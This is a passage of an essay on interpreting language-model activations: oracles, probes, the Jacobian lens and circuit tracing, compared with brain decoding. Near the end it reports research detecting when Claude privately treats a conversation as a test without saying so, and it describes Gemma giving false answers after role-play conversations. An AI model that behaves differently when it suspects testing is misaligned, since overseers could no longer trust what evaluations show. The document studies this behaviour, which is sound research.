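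The scores are hard to interpret because of *text inversion*. An oracle might reconstruct the prompt from the vector and then answer the question from that reconstruction. Since the vector determines the prompt, this could work for any question that the prompt answers, whether or not the original model had worked it out. The decoder's dictum has the same problem, which in a language model could affect almost every question about the text. The facts about fictional people avoid it because they weren't in the prompt.

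Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make the oracles' answers more reliable. They trained on better questions, supplied vectors from several layers, and added them at greater strength. On their set of tests, where guessing scores 0, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.44. Their oracles could match linear probes trained for a particular question but never clearly beat them.

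In one of their tests, an oracle had to explain why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last vector and 2.10 when given the last 50. If injectivity holds for this model, the 49 extra vectors added no information in the strict sense. The higher score would then show only that the oracle could use the information more easily when it was spread over several vectors, although a rise in accuracy is usually taken as evidence that context adds information. The same could happen in a brain recording, where it would be much harder to detect.

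Oracles also give wrong answers confidently, because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. When Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept only answers given at least eight times, accuracy rose from 47 to 94 per cent, but only 19 per cent of the questions still had an answer. In another test, the oracle said "No" so often that its accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a true case than for a false one 83 per cent of the time, so it had extracted much more than its answers showed.

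Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one model to describe a single vector in words and a second model to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewarded the models for making the rebuilt vector close to the original, so it didn't need questions with known answers. The best versions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

The descriptions still contain made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the method might name a king the text doesn't mention, because a description with the right theme can still help to rebuild the vector even if the king is wrong. Claims that appear at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true, so researchers check a vector's description against those of neighbouring vectors.

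### When the same direction changes sides

Many methods for reading activations assume that a direction keeps its meaning from one context to the next. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that some directions don't. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, recorded the vector at the answer, and fitted a linear probe

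φ(h) = w · h + b

to give factual answers higher scores than false ones. For each question, they subtracted the score of the false answer from the score of the factual one. The sum of these differences is the margin, and if it's negative, the probe is mostly getting the answers backwards.

After a short prompt that said it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of false answers, the first probe scored false answers to new questions higher than true ones. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was factual. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that separated true from false answers both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

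In longer conversations, the new probe also reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, ending with a negative margin, but its margin on general science questions stayed positive throughout. In one of these conversations, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The model's answers followed a similar pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy was still 95 per cent on general questions but had dropped from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras.

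Lampinen and colleagues inserted both conversations as if the model had written them. When they inserted a debate that another language model had written, with Gemma playing both sides, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and small in a 4-billion-parameter one.

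The direction may have represented factuality at first and the reverse later, or it may never have represented factuality and instead tracked something like what the current character would say. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation. If they're right, the direction may have kept the same meaning throughout and been mislabelled, like the response to redness that was mistaken for a response to ripeness. They tested only a few conversations and recorded the vectors after the answers were given, so they couldn't establish what effect these representations had on the answers.

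Under either explanation, the probe's codebook failed in a situation that its training data didn't include. This isn't evidence that the vector lacked the necessary context. If injectivity holds, the vector also determines the conversation that came before it. Let c be +1 where the direction has its original meaning and −1 where it is reversed. The correct reading is then

c × φ(h)

A linear probe can't calculate this product, even if separate probes could read c and φ(h) from the same vector. A more flexible decoder might, if it were trained on both kinds of conversation. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test such a decoder, and it could still fail in a third kind of conversation.

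### A lens that averages over contexts

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged over many contexts to build a single codebook for each layer. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change to a vector affects what the model says, now or later:

J = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t)

Here t′ is position t or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts and produces one table of numbers per layer. To read a vector, researchers multiply it by this table and apply the model's usual final step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector tends to make the model output.

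In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and it only counted to five. The lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. A single vector at an intermediate layer can therefore be enough to decode something the model hasn't said.

Each vocabulary token has its own lens direction, and there are more tokens than numbers in a vector, so the directions overlap like the three features in two units. Relatively few are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the patterns that a few such directions can form, and compare it to the *global workspace*, a theory in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and make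 many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is evidence that the network uses what the lens reads, unlike the locust with its wing signal.

The lens covers only part of what a vector represents. Most features lie outside the J-space, readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the basic version has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens. Because the lens averages over contexts, it also misses effects that cancel out. If a direction makes the model more likely to output "yes" in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero.

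Anthropic carried out the study and invited outside commentary. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the study changed while they were writing, partly in response to their questions. They helped develop the workspace theory, so they know it well but also have a stake in it. Gurnee and colleagues claim a similarity of function and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

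### Finding out why the pattern arose

Explaining a vector requires access to much more of the network than reading it does. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, describes a way to trace a model's computation on a particular prompt. The method replaces parts of the model with an approximation made of more interpretable features, then produces an *attribution graph*, whose links show how the features affect one another and the answer.

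*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model was representing possible rhymes such as "rabbit" by the end of that line, before it wrote any of the second.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6 by describing a single vector, taken from one layer at the line break. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors. They added the difference to the model's vector at the same position and layer. This steering worked about half the time, and the line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

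To explain how "rabbit" got there, a researcher has to go back to "carrot", "grab it" and the request for a rhyme, through all the layers that combined them. Suppose the prompt has 20 positions, the model has 18 layers, and 80 features are active at each position in each layer. The graph then starts with 28,800 active features and about 200 million possible links from them to features in later layers, at the same or later positions. Most links have little effect and can be left out, but the researcher has to trace the whole computation to find out which ones matter. Even then, the graph describes the approximation, which may differ from the original model.

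The four-step argument for the whole cortex is much more plausible as a claim about this kind of explanation than as a claim about decoding. Explaining a feature fully means tracing its causes back through earlier layers to the prompt and the weights. Decoding "rabbit" from the activations at the line break doesn't require tracing those causes.

### What follows for interpretability and for brains

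Language models remain hard to interpret even though researchers can record every activation. Probes still sometimes give reversed results, the answers from oracles trained to interpret activations can be guesses, and written descriptions of activations can get facts wrong, such as the name of a king. Researchers have the activations but lack a reliable way to translate them into what they represent. When a probe fails to find information, injectivity (different inputs producing different activations) suggests that the information was probably there in some form. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not be using the information it found.

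Labels can be as hard to get for artificial networks as they are for private thought. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know when Claude internally treats a conversation as a test without saying so. Nobody can look up the right answer, so they checked whether their method reported suspicion more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Both were true. This is reasonable evidence that the method tracks something real, but it doesn't show that any particular description is correct.

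Some of these results depend on conditions that brains don't meet. The injectivity theorem applies to prompts, which are sequences of tokens from a fixed list. A visual scene can vary continuously in more ways than a small group of neurons can, so different scenes may have to produce the same pattern. A patch of cortex also may not receive the whole scene. In a language model, every position can attend to all earlier ones, but in the monkey recordings only a few patterns in V1 helped predict activity in V2.

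Noise makes the difference between artificial networks and cortex larger. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that their algorithm still works if the error in each vector is less than half the distance between the closest candidates. A computer can easily keep the error below 0.0005. Cortical neurons vary so much between repetitions of the same stimulus that a gap this small relative to the signals would disappear.

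The recovery algorithm also needs to run the model thousands of times from the same starting point. An experimenter can show a person the same picture twice, but the second viewing starts from a different brain state, partly because the person has already seen it.
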